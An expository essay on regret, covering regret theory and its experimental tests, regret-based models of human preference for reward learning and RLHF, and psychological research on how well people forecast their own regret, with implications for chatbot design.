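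Evidence from brain damage suggests that people learn to anticipate regret partly by feeling it. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (2004), Camille and colleagues studied a small group of patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Patients and healthy volunteers repeatedly chose between two gambles and rated how they felt about the result. Sometimes they saw only the result of the gamble they had chosen, and sometimes they saw both results. The volunteers' feelings about a win or loss depended on the other gamble's result, and over time they made choices that reduced their future regret. The patients did not report regret and did not learn to avoid it. The study is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it had few patients and their damage can affect other kinds of learning.

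### Event-splitting and later tests

Unlike the feedback experiments, many early tests of regret theory changed how the payoffs of two gambles lined up, as in the three-option circle, and checked whether preferences moved as the theory predicted. In 1993 Robert Sugden, one of the theory's inventors, and Chris Starmer found that another effect, called event-splitting, could explain a substantial part of these results. In event-splitting, people give an event more weight when they see it as two separate events than when they see it as one.

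The two explanations can easily be confused. In one example, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Gamble A pays £10 on tickets 1 to 40, and gamble B pays £6 on tickets 1 to 60. A table comparing them needs separate columns for tickets 1 to 40, 41 to 60 and 61 to 100, so B's prize appears in two columns and A's in only one. If A's prize is moved to tickets 61 to 100, the table needs only two columns, and each prize appears once.

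If *Q*(*x*) = *x*|*x*| and utility is the amount of money, regret theory predicts a narrow preference for B in the original arrangement, with a weighted sum of 0.4 × 16 − 0.2 × 36 = −0.8. After the move it predicts a clear preference for A, with 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 36 = 18.4. But event-splitting would also push people towards A, because B has lost its extra column. A researcher who saw the shift could not tell whether regret or the table's layout caused it.

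Bleichrodt and colleagues measured *Q* in a way that avoids the problem. Their questions used only two states, and each option paid a different amount in each, so no event was split in two. They recruited 82 students and analysed the answers of 56, after excluding those who were extremely cautious or made choices that were plainly worse for them. For each student, they first found six sums of money that were equally spaced in utility, which ran from €200 to €1,220 for the median student. They then looked for the probability at which a chance of missing a larger gap balanced a chance of missing a smaller one.

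*Q* was mostly convex for 30 students, as regret theory assumes, concave for 12 and mixed for the other 14. In the median results, however, *Q* curved upwards only after the first step. With *Q* set to 1 for a gap of one step, the values for gaps of two, three, four and five steps were 1.53, 2.25, 3.18 and 4.33. Doubling the smallest gap therefore multiplied its weight by about one and a half, but regret aversion requires the weight to more than double.

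The direction of the circle of preferences depends on these figures and on how far apart the payoffs in the table are. If they are one measured step apart, A's single large advantage over B counts for 1.53 and its two small disadvantages count for 2, so B beats A and the whole circle reverses. If they are two steps apart, A beats B only narrowly, by 3.18 to 3.06. The measurements were also not fully consistent. When Bleichrodt and colleagues measured the two-step gap again with different sums of money, the median answers implied a value of about 2.8 instead of about 1.5. They concluded that something besides utility and regret was influencing the choices.

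Two of the same researchers later helped test more directly for circular preferences. In *A tailor-made test of intransitive choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each person's preferences and used the results to build choices in which that person should have shown a circular preference, but very few people did. Prospect theory predicted their choices better. It can give each option its own value, but it allows for people distorting probabilities and judging outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point.

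This suggests that regret rarely causes circular preferences, even when researchers look for them, which is reassuring for developers of reward models. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that people try to avoid regret. Standard prospect theory gives no obvious reason to expect people to choose differently because they will see the result of the gamble they turned down, or because a ticket is in an envelope. The evidence for anticipated regret is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula that made the idea famous.

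### Should a learner respect regret aversion or correct for it?

Suppose a system learns that someone regularly gives up money to avoid regret. It could treat avoiding regret as one of the person's values and recommend options they are unlikely to regret. Or it could treat the avoidance as a bias and recommend what it estimates the person would choose without that bias.

The argument for respecting people's wish to avoid regret is that regret hurts. Giving up €5 to avoid a week of regret may be as sensible as paying €5 for a quieter hotel room. Bell thought that including regret might improve expected utility theory both as a description of how people choose and as a guide to how they should. Loomes and Sugden also defended taking regret into account as rational. A financial adviser who ignored a client's dread of regret might recommend an investment with a higher average return that the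 client would then sell in a panic or lose sleep over.

However, regret aversion can lead people to pay for nothing. Suppose A in the table now carries a fee of 0.1 in every state, so it pays −0.1, 0.9 or 1.9. A now offers plainly worse chances than B, which pays 0, 1 or 2 with the same probabilities. With *Q*(*x*) = *x*|*x*|, the person still prefers A, by an unweighted sum of 1.19. In discussing how to advise people, Bleichrodt and colleagues call regret "the irrational part of preferences" and present their method as a way to measure utility without it. People also predict their own regret imperfectly, so they may pay to avoid a feeling that would have been mild or never come.

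Both answers are partly right, depending on whether the person would actually feel the regret. If they would, the regret makes them worse off, and a system meant to promote their welfare should count it at its likely size rather than the size they fear. If they will never learn how the other option turned out, or would soon stop minding, the system has much less reason to give up other benefits to prevent it. The system would therefore have to estimate separately how much someone wants each outcome and how much they want to avoid regret. It often can't do this from their choices alone, because either motive could lead to a cautious choice.

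The Postcode Lottery shows why the separation matters. A woman might buy a ticket every month only because she could not bear to watch her neighbours win without her. The ticket spares her some worry, so buying it may be reasonable, but she has little interest in gambling and would probably be happier if the lottery had never come to her street. A system that inferred from her purchases that she enjoys lotteries would offer her more of them. It could learn better by asking whether she would still buy the ticket if she would never find out which postcode had won.

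## Regret as a mathematical model of human preferences

Technical regret measures how far an action falls short of the best one available, and it can be large even when no one feels anything. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay, on average, 60 cents and 50 cents a play. Each play on the worse machine adds 10 cents to the program's regret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses a standard definition of a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time, though it may make thousands of bad choices along the way.

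Technical regret can differ from the emotion in either direction. A woman who turned down a job abroad to look after her father has no technical regret if staying was the right choice, but she may still miss the career she gave up. Someone who takes out an expensive mortgage and never hears of a cheaper one has high technical regret and may feel none.

Since 2022, researchers have used technical regret to model how people choose between two examples of behaviour. If they are right, the comparisons that developers already collect for RLHF contain judgements about what someone did and what they could have done instead.

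### Summed reward and regret

In the 2017 Atari experiment, people compared short clips of a program's play. Researchers call such a clip a segment, meaning a series of situations and the actions taken in them. To learn from the comparisons, developers must assume something about how people choose. Most have assumed that every action earns some amount of reward and that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher total.

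Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that this ignores where a segment ends. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its total is higher, but most people would probably prefer the second car's driving.

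Their alternative uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. *V\**(*s*) is the total reward that can be expected from situation *s* onwards if every action from then on is the best possible. *Q\**(*s*,*a*) is the total that can be expected if the next action is *a* and every later action is the best possible. When *a* is itself a best action, the two are equal. Otherwise *Q\** is lower, and the gap is the cost of choosing *a*. The regret of a segment σ is the sum of these gaps:

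$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \right]$$

The chance that someone prefers segment 1 then depends on how much less regret it has:

$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret as the score.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, so *V\** at the start is −5. One segment consists of two steps towards the goal and the other of two steps away from it.

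| Action | *V\** before the step | *Q\** of the step | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step towards the goal | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Second step towards the goal | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| First step away from the goal | −5 | −7 | 2 |
| Second step away from the goal | −6 | −8 | 2 |

The first step away has a *Q\** of −7 because its reward is −1 and it leaves six more steps to take. The rewards in each segment add up to −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each half the time. The segments' regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that about 98% will choose the steps towards the goal. This percentage depends on the units of reward. If each step had a reward of −0.5, the gap in regret would be 2 and the prediction 88%, so researchers have to fit the scale to people's choices.

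Unlike the regret theory of 1982, this model gives each segment a single score by comparing it with the best possible behaviour, so its preferences can't be circular.

The model also excludes luck, which affects much of the regret that people feel. *Q\** averages over everything that might follow an action, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses. Knox and colleagues define a second version that uses what actually happened, so buying a winning ticket has less regret than buying a losing one. The two versions differ much as regretting a choice differs from regretting its outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

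### Which preferences reveal the best behaviour?

A preference model is "identifiable" if unlimited preferences that follow it would be enough to work out which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model has this property and that the summed-reward model lacks it in several settings.

The proof relies on regret never being negative. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so they rank highest when someone who judges by regret compares every possible pair of segments. The top-ranked segments then show which actions are best in each situation.

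To see how summed reward can fail, suppose a person can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning some prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Someone who always prefers the higher total will rank a winning gamble first, the safe action second and a losing gamble third, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their preferences can't be used to tell whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret will rank the gamble above the safe action if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

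Randomness in people's choices helps the summed-reward model here, because how often they choose one segment over another gives information about the size of the prize. But it doesn't help with tasks that can end at different times, such as reaching a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect a comparison between two segments of the same length, so a learner can't distinguish a reward of -1 per step from a reward of +1. An agent that loses a point for every step will hurry to the goal, while one that gains a point for every step will avoid the goal forever. The regret model can distinguish the two rewards because the best actions are different under each.

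The theorem assumes people who judge by regret and compare every possible pair of segments infinitely often. It gives developers a reason to hope that real people judge this way, but no evidence that they do. It also guarantees less than full knowledge of what someone values, because it defines two sets of rewards as equivalent if the same actions in the task are best under both.

### The delivery experiment

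Knox and colleagues studied the preferences of real people, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Each move cost money, coins earned some back, reaching the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. They then saw 40 to 50 pairs of short routes and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

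Each model's score was its average penalty, the same negative logarithm that developers use to fit reward models, so lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These scores correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model predicted people's choices best, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

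A second analysis tested more directly whether people considered where each route was heading. Among pairs whose totals differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more. This supports the idea that people compare what the driver did with what the driver could have done, or at least that they consider more than the rewards in the clip.

The researchers also used the preferences to train simulated drivers. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-perfect driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, its drivers performed worse than one that moved at random.

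However, participants weren't expressing their own values, because the researchers had told them what everything was worth and asked them to make as much money as possible. The van also went wherever the driver steered it, so the experiment could not show whether people excuse a good decision that turns out badly.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, developers who assume they judge by summed reward will misread the data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the developers' model then learns the "advantage" of each action, which is *Q\** minus *V\**, or the negative of its regret. In the earlier example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The developers then treat these numbers as rewards.

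Treating advantages as rewards does no harm if the model learns them exactly. The best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a program that maximises the total will still choose the best actions. It may learn faster than from the true rewards, because each score already reflects later consequences.

But preferences between segments of equal length don't determine the zero point of the learned scores. Suppose every score is 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Stepping back and forth then earns one point per round trip, and a program that maximises its total will never reach the goal. If the scores are too low, the program may rush to finish a task that it should continue.

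Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids, using simulated preferences. In each run they compared two approaches: treating the advantage as a reward, and choosing the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better approach was the one they had predicted from whether any round trip had a positive total. They recommend choosing the highest-advantage action directly. Developers who want to keep the usual method can reduce the problem by including segments that continue after the task ends, where every further step earns zero reward.

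The same reasoning suggests a new interpretation of chatbot training. A rater usually compares two single answers, and the training algorithm treats each answer as if the conversation ended there. This is strange if the score is a reward, because an answer can affect everything that follows. But if the reward model has learned advantages, the score already reflects the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer makes sense. In a talk on this work, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) hypothesized that annotators do judge by regret and that this match with the training method helps explain why RLHF works so well. The grid experiments don't test that hypothesis.

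Even if it is correct, the new interpretation doesn't change what a chatbot learns. Two drafts written for the same request start from the same situation, so *V\** is the same for both and cancels out:

$$\text{regret}(\text{mild}) - \text{regret}(\text{harsh}) = Q^*(\text{harsh}) - Q^*(\text{mild})$$

A regret model trained on choices people make during a quarrel will therefore favour the harsh draft, just as an ordinary reward model would. Developers who want a chatbot to learn from what people think the next day still have to wait until then to ask them.

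### Teaching people to judge by regret

Developers could help people answer in the way the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with similar delivery tasks in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They first showed groups of about 40 people either the total reward or the regret next to each route. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved towards the model whose numbers they saw. Developers can't show these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires knowing the rewards they are trying to learn.

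But they can train their raters. Two groups of ten people each learned to calculate one of the two quantities, regret or summed reward, and practised using it to choose routes. Both groups' choices moved towards the intended model. Compared with an untrained group's choices, the regret group's choices produced good simulated drivers more often, and the summed-reward group's less often.

Training in regret did not carry over well to a new task. When people practised with the van and then judged the routes of a spaceship, those trained in summed reward kept using it, but the judgements of those trained in regret fitted the regret model no better than those of untrained people. The regret-trained group also reported more difficulty concentrating. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules was tiring. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because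 untrained people's judgements already fitted the regret model better than the summed-reward group's judgements fitted the model that group had practised.

The easiest change was to reword the question, which the researchers tested with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made little difference compared with "Which path do you prefer?" In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge the outcome. Instead, the question moved choices significantly towards the regret model, which assumes people judge the decision. Wording can affect choices, but researchers can't yet reliably predict how.

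Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't show whether they succeeded, because participants again used rewards the researchers had given them. If raters judged messages to real friends, training them to look for "better decision-making" might also teach them what the trainers consider a good decision.

The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. People who judge by outcomes can tell a system that winning the lottery is better than losing, and people who judge by regret can tell it that buying the ticket was a mistake.

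### Regret-based training for robots and language models

Newer methods skip the reward model and adjust a program's behaviour directly from preferences. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) did this using advantages. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) objected in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that advantage isn't quite the same as regret, because *Q\** assumes that whoever took an action then acted perfectly, which is often untrue of the programs that produce training data.

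Suppose a steep shortcut is the best route for an expert driver and the worst for a novice. A learner trained on both drivers' trips, without labels for who was driving, may treat the shortcut's results as random. Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with the program that produced it. They replace *Q\** with the expected total reward if that program continues as usual, and define regret as *V\** minus this total.

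They tested the method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, with four kinds of dataset. It had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 comparisons and beat Contrastive Preference Learning in 22. The gap was widest for picking an object out of a bin. With few comparisons and data from programs of mixed ability, the new method succeeded 84% of the time, Contrastive Preference Learning 18%, and a method that first learned summed rewards 48%. But for opening a door, the summed-reward method did better with every kind of dataset.

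The researchers simulated all the preferences in these 24 comparisons rather than collecting them from people. They trained a program to perform each task perfectly, used it to estimate the regret of each segment, and labelled the segment with less regret as preferred. The results therefore show that a learner can do well when its teacher judges by regret, as the method assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also recommends simulating human preferences from regret, citing the 2022 delivery experiment. As more studies do this, more regret-based methods will succeed without adding evidence about how people judge.

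Kim and colleagues adapted the approach to language models in a method called RePO. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with the alternatives, and they cite psychological research on both habits. RePO's score for a step has two parts. The first rises as the model being trained becomes more likely to produce that step than it was when training began. The second penalises how far the program that wrote the answer would stray from ideal behaviour in the steps that follow.

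The table compares RePO with two methods that don't use regret. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. KTO draws on prospect theory, a rival to regret theory. All the figures are for the same four-billion-parameter model. The first two rows show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model, and the last two show the model's accuracy in mathematics.

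| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 12.8% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 55.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 25.4% | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K | 78.8% | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| MATH | 61.2% | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO clearly outperformed DPO but did about as well as KTO, so its gains over DPO don't show that regret is a uniquely good account of preferences.

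Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the full ones. Training with 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K by five points on a smaller model but barely changed RePO's. They conclude that RePO already ranks unfinished work below the finished version, a tendency they attribute to people.

But people didn't supply the preferences here either. For general questions, an AI model rated the answers, and the researchers paired the highest-rated answer with another chosen at random. For mathematics, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Nobody in these studies, including the delivery experiments, reported feeling regret. A chatbot trained with RePO on quick ratings would not learn whether people later wished they had ignored its advice.

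### When raters can't recognise the best action

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when people have little expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad routes were obvious but the best route was usually hard to find. The regret model still predicted choices better than summed reward did, so it can tolerate some mistakes.

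The regret model is less suited to mistakes that many raters share. *SP3O* (2026) objects that it requires raters to know how the environment works, and proposes a model that requires less knowledge. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) suggests adding the rewards in a segment to the rater's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. This model also covers people who judge only by summed reward, since their estimate can be set to zero. By contrast, a learner that assumes regret when people are judging by summed reward can end up pursuing goals they don't share.

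When raters judge personal advice, their choices can depend as much on what they expect to happen as on what they value. Two people may both choose to send a friend the harsh draft of a message, one because they expect it to bring an apology and the other because they want to hurt the friend. The regret model assumes that both know how the friend will respond, so if the friend goes silent, it treats the silence as something they were both willing to accept. A model that includes each person's own forecast allows for the first to have been mistaken, but it can't tell the two apart from their choice of draft alone.

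## How well people predict their own regret

Premise 2 of the case for regret depends partly on how well people can predict the feeling. Psychologists call a guess about one's own later feelings an affective forecast. If someone about to send a harsh message can accurately predict how much they will regret it, a chatbot can learn from that forecast before the message does any damage.

People usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but they are much worse at predicting how strongly they will feel (Happier Lives Institute, *Affective forecasting*, 2022). The typical error is to overestimate how strong a feeling will be or how long it will last, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias (*Affective forecasting*, 2005).

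One cause is focalism, in which people think about the event and forget how much else will be on their minds. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. The error shrank, but did not disappear, when fans first considered what else they would be doing in the following days.

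People also underestimate their ability to explain bad events away. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, call this ability the psychological immune system. In an experiment they describe, people who received an unflattering personality assessment were less upset when it came from a computer than when it came from a clinician, presumably because a computer's assessment is easier to dismiss. People who only imagined receiving the assessment expected to feel equally bad either way.

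In *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making*, Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016) looked for the same bias in everyday regret. For eight days, 108 people rated how much they regretted a decision they had made and how much they expected to regret one they had yet to make. They expected regret for 70% of future decisions but felt it for only 30% of past ones. People who expect regret can act to prevent it, so this gap doesn't mean that most of the forecasts were wrong. If the sender foresees regret and avoids it by deleting the draft, a simple comparison would count a useful warning as a false alarm.

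### Missed trains and near wins

In *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004), Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson found that subway riders who had narrowly missed a train reported no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin. Yet riders expected to feel more regret, and to blame themselves more, after a narrow miss. Most people likewise think it would be worse to miss a flight by five minutes than by an hour, because they can easily imagine having caught it.

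The same researchers ran a contest in which students put household products in order of price. Each student made two arrangements and entered one for a prize. Some students predicted how much regret they would feel if the arrangement they had rejected turned out to be right, and others actually lost that way. Again, the students who lost felt less regret than the others had predicted. Levine and colleagues later calculated that predicted regret exceeded felt regret by 0.69 standard deviations in the contest and 0.81 in the first subway study. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

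Gilbert and his co-authors attributed the results to people's skill at avoiding self-blame. They suggested that people who pay to avoid future regret "may be buying emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

That is good advice for someone who wants to feel better, but a system trying to learn a person's values should be more careful. A rider who blames the train doors may feel no regret and still have been wrong to stop for coffee. The sender of the harsh message may decide the next day that the friend was oversensitive. In both cases, the regret the person predicted could be better evidence of what they care about than what they felt afterward.

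Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) found the opposite error in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*. They noticed that losers in the 2004 contest had received a small consolation prize, which might have helped them see the loss as a minor win. They repeated the contest without the consolation prize, using 92 students and a real $10 prize. Students marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line.

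| | Regret imagined | Regret felt |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected arrangement was right | 104 mm | 146 mm |
| Both arrangements were wrong | 69 mm | 66 mm |

This time people underestimated their regret after a near win and were about right after a clear loss. Experiencing a near win also changed what people did next. In a card game where each extra card could win a dollar or lose everything, 78% of those who had just experienced a near win declined another card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined one.

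The size of this reversal is uncertain. Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded students who suspected that the games were rigged or that the money wasn't real. Twelve of the 30 students who experienced a near win were suspicious, and they averaged 95 millimetres of regret. Including them would lower the group's average to about 125, half as far above the forecast.

In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), Nick Sevdalis and Nigel Harvey found that people can overestimate or underestimate their future regret. In the first study, people who made reasonably high offers in a negotiation but unexpectedly failed to get a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. The Association for Psychological Science's *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making* attributes their mild regret to the sensible offers they had made, which fits the theory that regret depends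 partly on whether a person can justify the choice. In the second study, students who got higher marks than they expected felt slightly more regret and less joy than they had predicted.

Sevdalis and Harvey advise people to discount the regret they anticipate when making a decision. This advice would have helped the negotiators but made the students' forecasts of regret worse.

### Choices that can be undone

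People also fail to foresee what will help them come to terms with a choice. Gilbert and Ebert taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs, then asked each of them to keep one of two prints and give up the other. Only some could swap the prints during the next few days. Students who predicted their feelings thought that being able to swap would make no difference, but those who could not swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than those who could. Only one student asked to swap. The difference remained, though less clearly, six days after the chance to swap had ended.

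Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment because students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. They let 60 students choose an art poster and only then told them whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher among the nine posters than they had before, while those who could exchange it had hardly changed their ranking. Forecasters again expected no difference between the groups. When the researchers described the study to other people, most wanted to be able to exchange the poster.

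These experiments measured liking rather than regret, and each had fewer than 30 people who lived with their choice. But they suggest how a chatbot could go wrong by trusting people's forecasts. If it asked people which purchase they would regret least, they might choose the one with the longest return period, then spend weeks looking for faults in it. The right to a refund could easily be worth that trouble for an expensive mistake, but probably not for a poster.

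### How much of the bias comes from the question?

In a typical forecasting study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, the researchers ask them how happy they are without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people misread the first question as being about how they will feel when the event comes to mind. If so, they are predicting their feelings when thinking about the event but later reporting their general happiness.

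They tested this with 394 students who had a preferred candidate in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Just after he won, half rated their general happiness and the other half rated their happiness about the result. Among supporters of his opponent, John McCain, those who rated their general happiness were far happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. Those who rated their happiness about the result were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted.

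A second study supported the explanation. About three quarters of the 99 students who answered the general question about a future election said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind. In a third study, about exam grades, students made less extreme forecasts when two extra questions clarified what was being asked. Their predicted happiness after a disappointing grade rose from 4.3 to 5.1 on a nine-point scale.

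Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier forecasting studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. On average, people overestimated their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations, but the error depended on how and when researchers asked about the feelings.

| Question about the feeling | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

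Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified others, included experiments designed to reduce the bias, and recorded some results the wrong way round. Their corrections raised both figures in the bottom row of the table to about 0.5.

In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) rejected most of the corrections and ran a new experiment. Some people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, giving an average of 4.9 out of 9. Others read the whole article and averaged 4.3 if they rated their feelings immediately, but 2.9 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. The researchers treat the predictions as accurate for immediate feelings because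 the 0.6-point gap could be chance, but it could also be a small bias that the experiment was too small to confirm.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, but they disagree about how well people predict their feelings about the event itself. People probably overestimate those feelings too, but by less. This is fairly encouraging for anyone building a chatbot that asks "How much will you regret sending this?" and, the next day, "How much do you regret sending it?", because both questions are about the message rather than the user's general mood.

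However, the wording does not fully explain the errors. Levine and colleagues classified the first subway study as one that asked people immediately, when they should still have been thinking about the train, but its error of 0.81 was the largest in that group.

A system would also have to distinguish how strongly someone feels regret when they think of an event from how much that regret affects their life. Someone may feel strong regret whenever they think of the message but think of it only twice a year. Their answer to a direct question is good evidence that the friendship matters to them, but it would greatly exaggerate how much the message has harmed their life.

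### Errors of size and errors of order

Exaggerated forecasts of regret can still be useful. Suppose someone can send a harsh message now or wait until tomorrow, and would feel some regret either way, which we measure on a ten-point scale.

| Choice | Regret they would feel | Forecast if they overstate both by half | Forecast if they overstate one more than the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it now | 6 | 9 | 7 |
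| Wait until tomorrow | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If the sender overstates both regrets by 50%, the forecasts are too high but still in the right order. A system that knows about the bias can divide by 1.5 to recover the true figures, and a system that doesn't know will still recommend waiting. In the last column, the sender doubles the regret of waiting but adds only a sixth to the regret of sending, so the system recommends sending the draft. Dividing by 1.5 doesn't correct this, because it gives about 4.7 for sending and 5.3 for waiting, which leaves sending with the lower regret.

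When outcomes are uncertain, people can rank their future regrets correctly and still be led to the wrong choice. Suppose a traveller would feel regret of 3 about wasting an hour by leaving early for a train, and 5 about missing it. Leaving late has an even chance of missing the train, so its average regret is 2.5 and it is the better choice. If the traveller forecasts the wasted hour correctly but puts the missed train at 8, the order is still right, but the average for leaving late rises to 4, and a system that uses the forecasts will recommend leaving early. Overstating both regrets by the same factor would not have changed the recommendation.

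Some prediction errors look about the same size for good and bad feelings. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people offered to divide something with another person and predicted how they would feel if the other accepted or refused. They overestimated both their good feelings after acceptance and their bad feelings after refusal by about 9%. People's feelings about events may also generally be stronger in advance. *Looking forward, looking back* (2007) reports five experiments in which people felt more intense emotion when anticipating events, from Thanksgiving to annoying noises, than when looking back on them.

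The studies of regret itself mostly suggest that forecasting errors vary by situation. Subway riders expected narrow and clear misses to differ in regret, but they did not. In Fernandez-Duque and Landers's contest, students' forecasts were 28% too low for narrow losses and about right for clear losses, so no single factor could correct both. A system that learned from the subway riders to lower forecasts for narrow misses would have made the students' forecasts even less accurate.

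Forecasts are also a poor guide to which of two people will feel worse. Mathieu and Gosling's meta-analysis of 16 forecasting studies, cited by Levine and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and experienced emotion. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the person who predicts the stronger feeling will have it only about 59% of the time. In the election study, the correlation was 0.89 when students rated their feelings about the result. But that figure combines supporters of both candidates, so much of it reflects the easy prediction that the winner's supporters would be happier.

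Most of this evidence compares the average forecast of one group with the average feeling of another, or compares one person with another. It can't show whether the choices a particular user expects to regret more are the ones they do regret more, which matters when a chatbot is advising that user. Until someone tests this, developers could reasonably have the chatbot suggest a pause when a user forecasts strong regret, but they shouldn't use small differences between forecasts to choose among options. To correct the forecasts, they would also have to collect later reports of actual regret, and probably estimate a separate correction for each kind of decision.

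### Can machines predict regret better?

A system might avoid these errors by making its own predictions of people's regret. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, tried this with social media. For a week, 21 people, mostly students, wore an $80 smartwatch and rated their regret after social media sessions, 1,445 in total. The researchers then trained models to predict, before a session began, whether it would bring more regret than usual. The models used the watch's readings and information such as the time of day and which app the person had just used.

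Given one session that a person regretted more than usual and one that they regretted less, the models picked out the more regretted one about 74% of the time, or 73% without watch data. But the models were accurate enough for individual use for only 5 of the 19 people with suitable watch data. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session, but that gap can't be measured before the session starts. The study did not ask people to forecast their own regret, so it is unclear whether the models predicted it better than the people themselves would have.

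Ahmed and colleagues describe a study by Guo and colleagues that used a language model to analyse more than 34,000 phone screenshots. Regret was highest when people strayed from what they had picked up the phone to do, but the study explained regret afterwards rather than predicting it. *Hi-EF* (2024) has AI models predict a person's next emotion during an interaction with someone else, which is a much shorter forecast than regret the next day.

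The closest comparison of language models with human forecasters, *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), tested predictions of behaviour rather than feelings. Language models and human raters predicted how people described in short scenarios would respond to digital programmes for changing health habits. The models did as well as the raters, but both sets of predictions differed from what real people did. The researchers attribute the remaining error to the difference between imagining behaviour and carrying it out. They also note that language models reproduce some human biases, so a model trained on millions of people's worries about the future might exaggerate regret just as people do.

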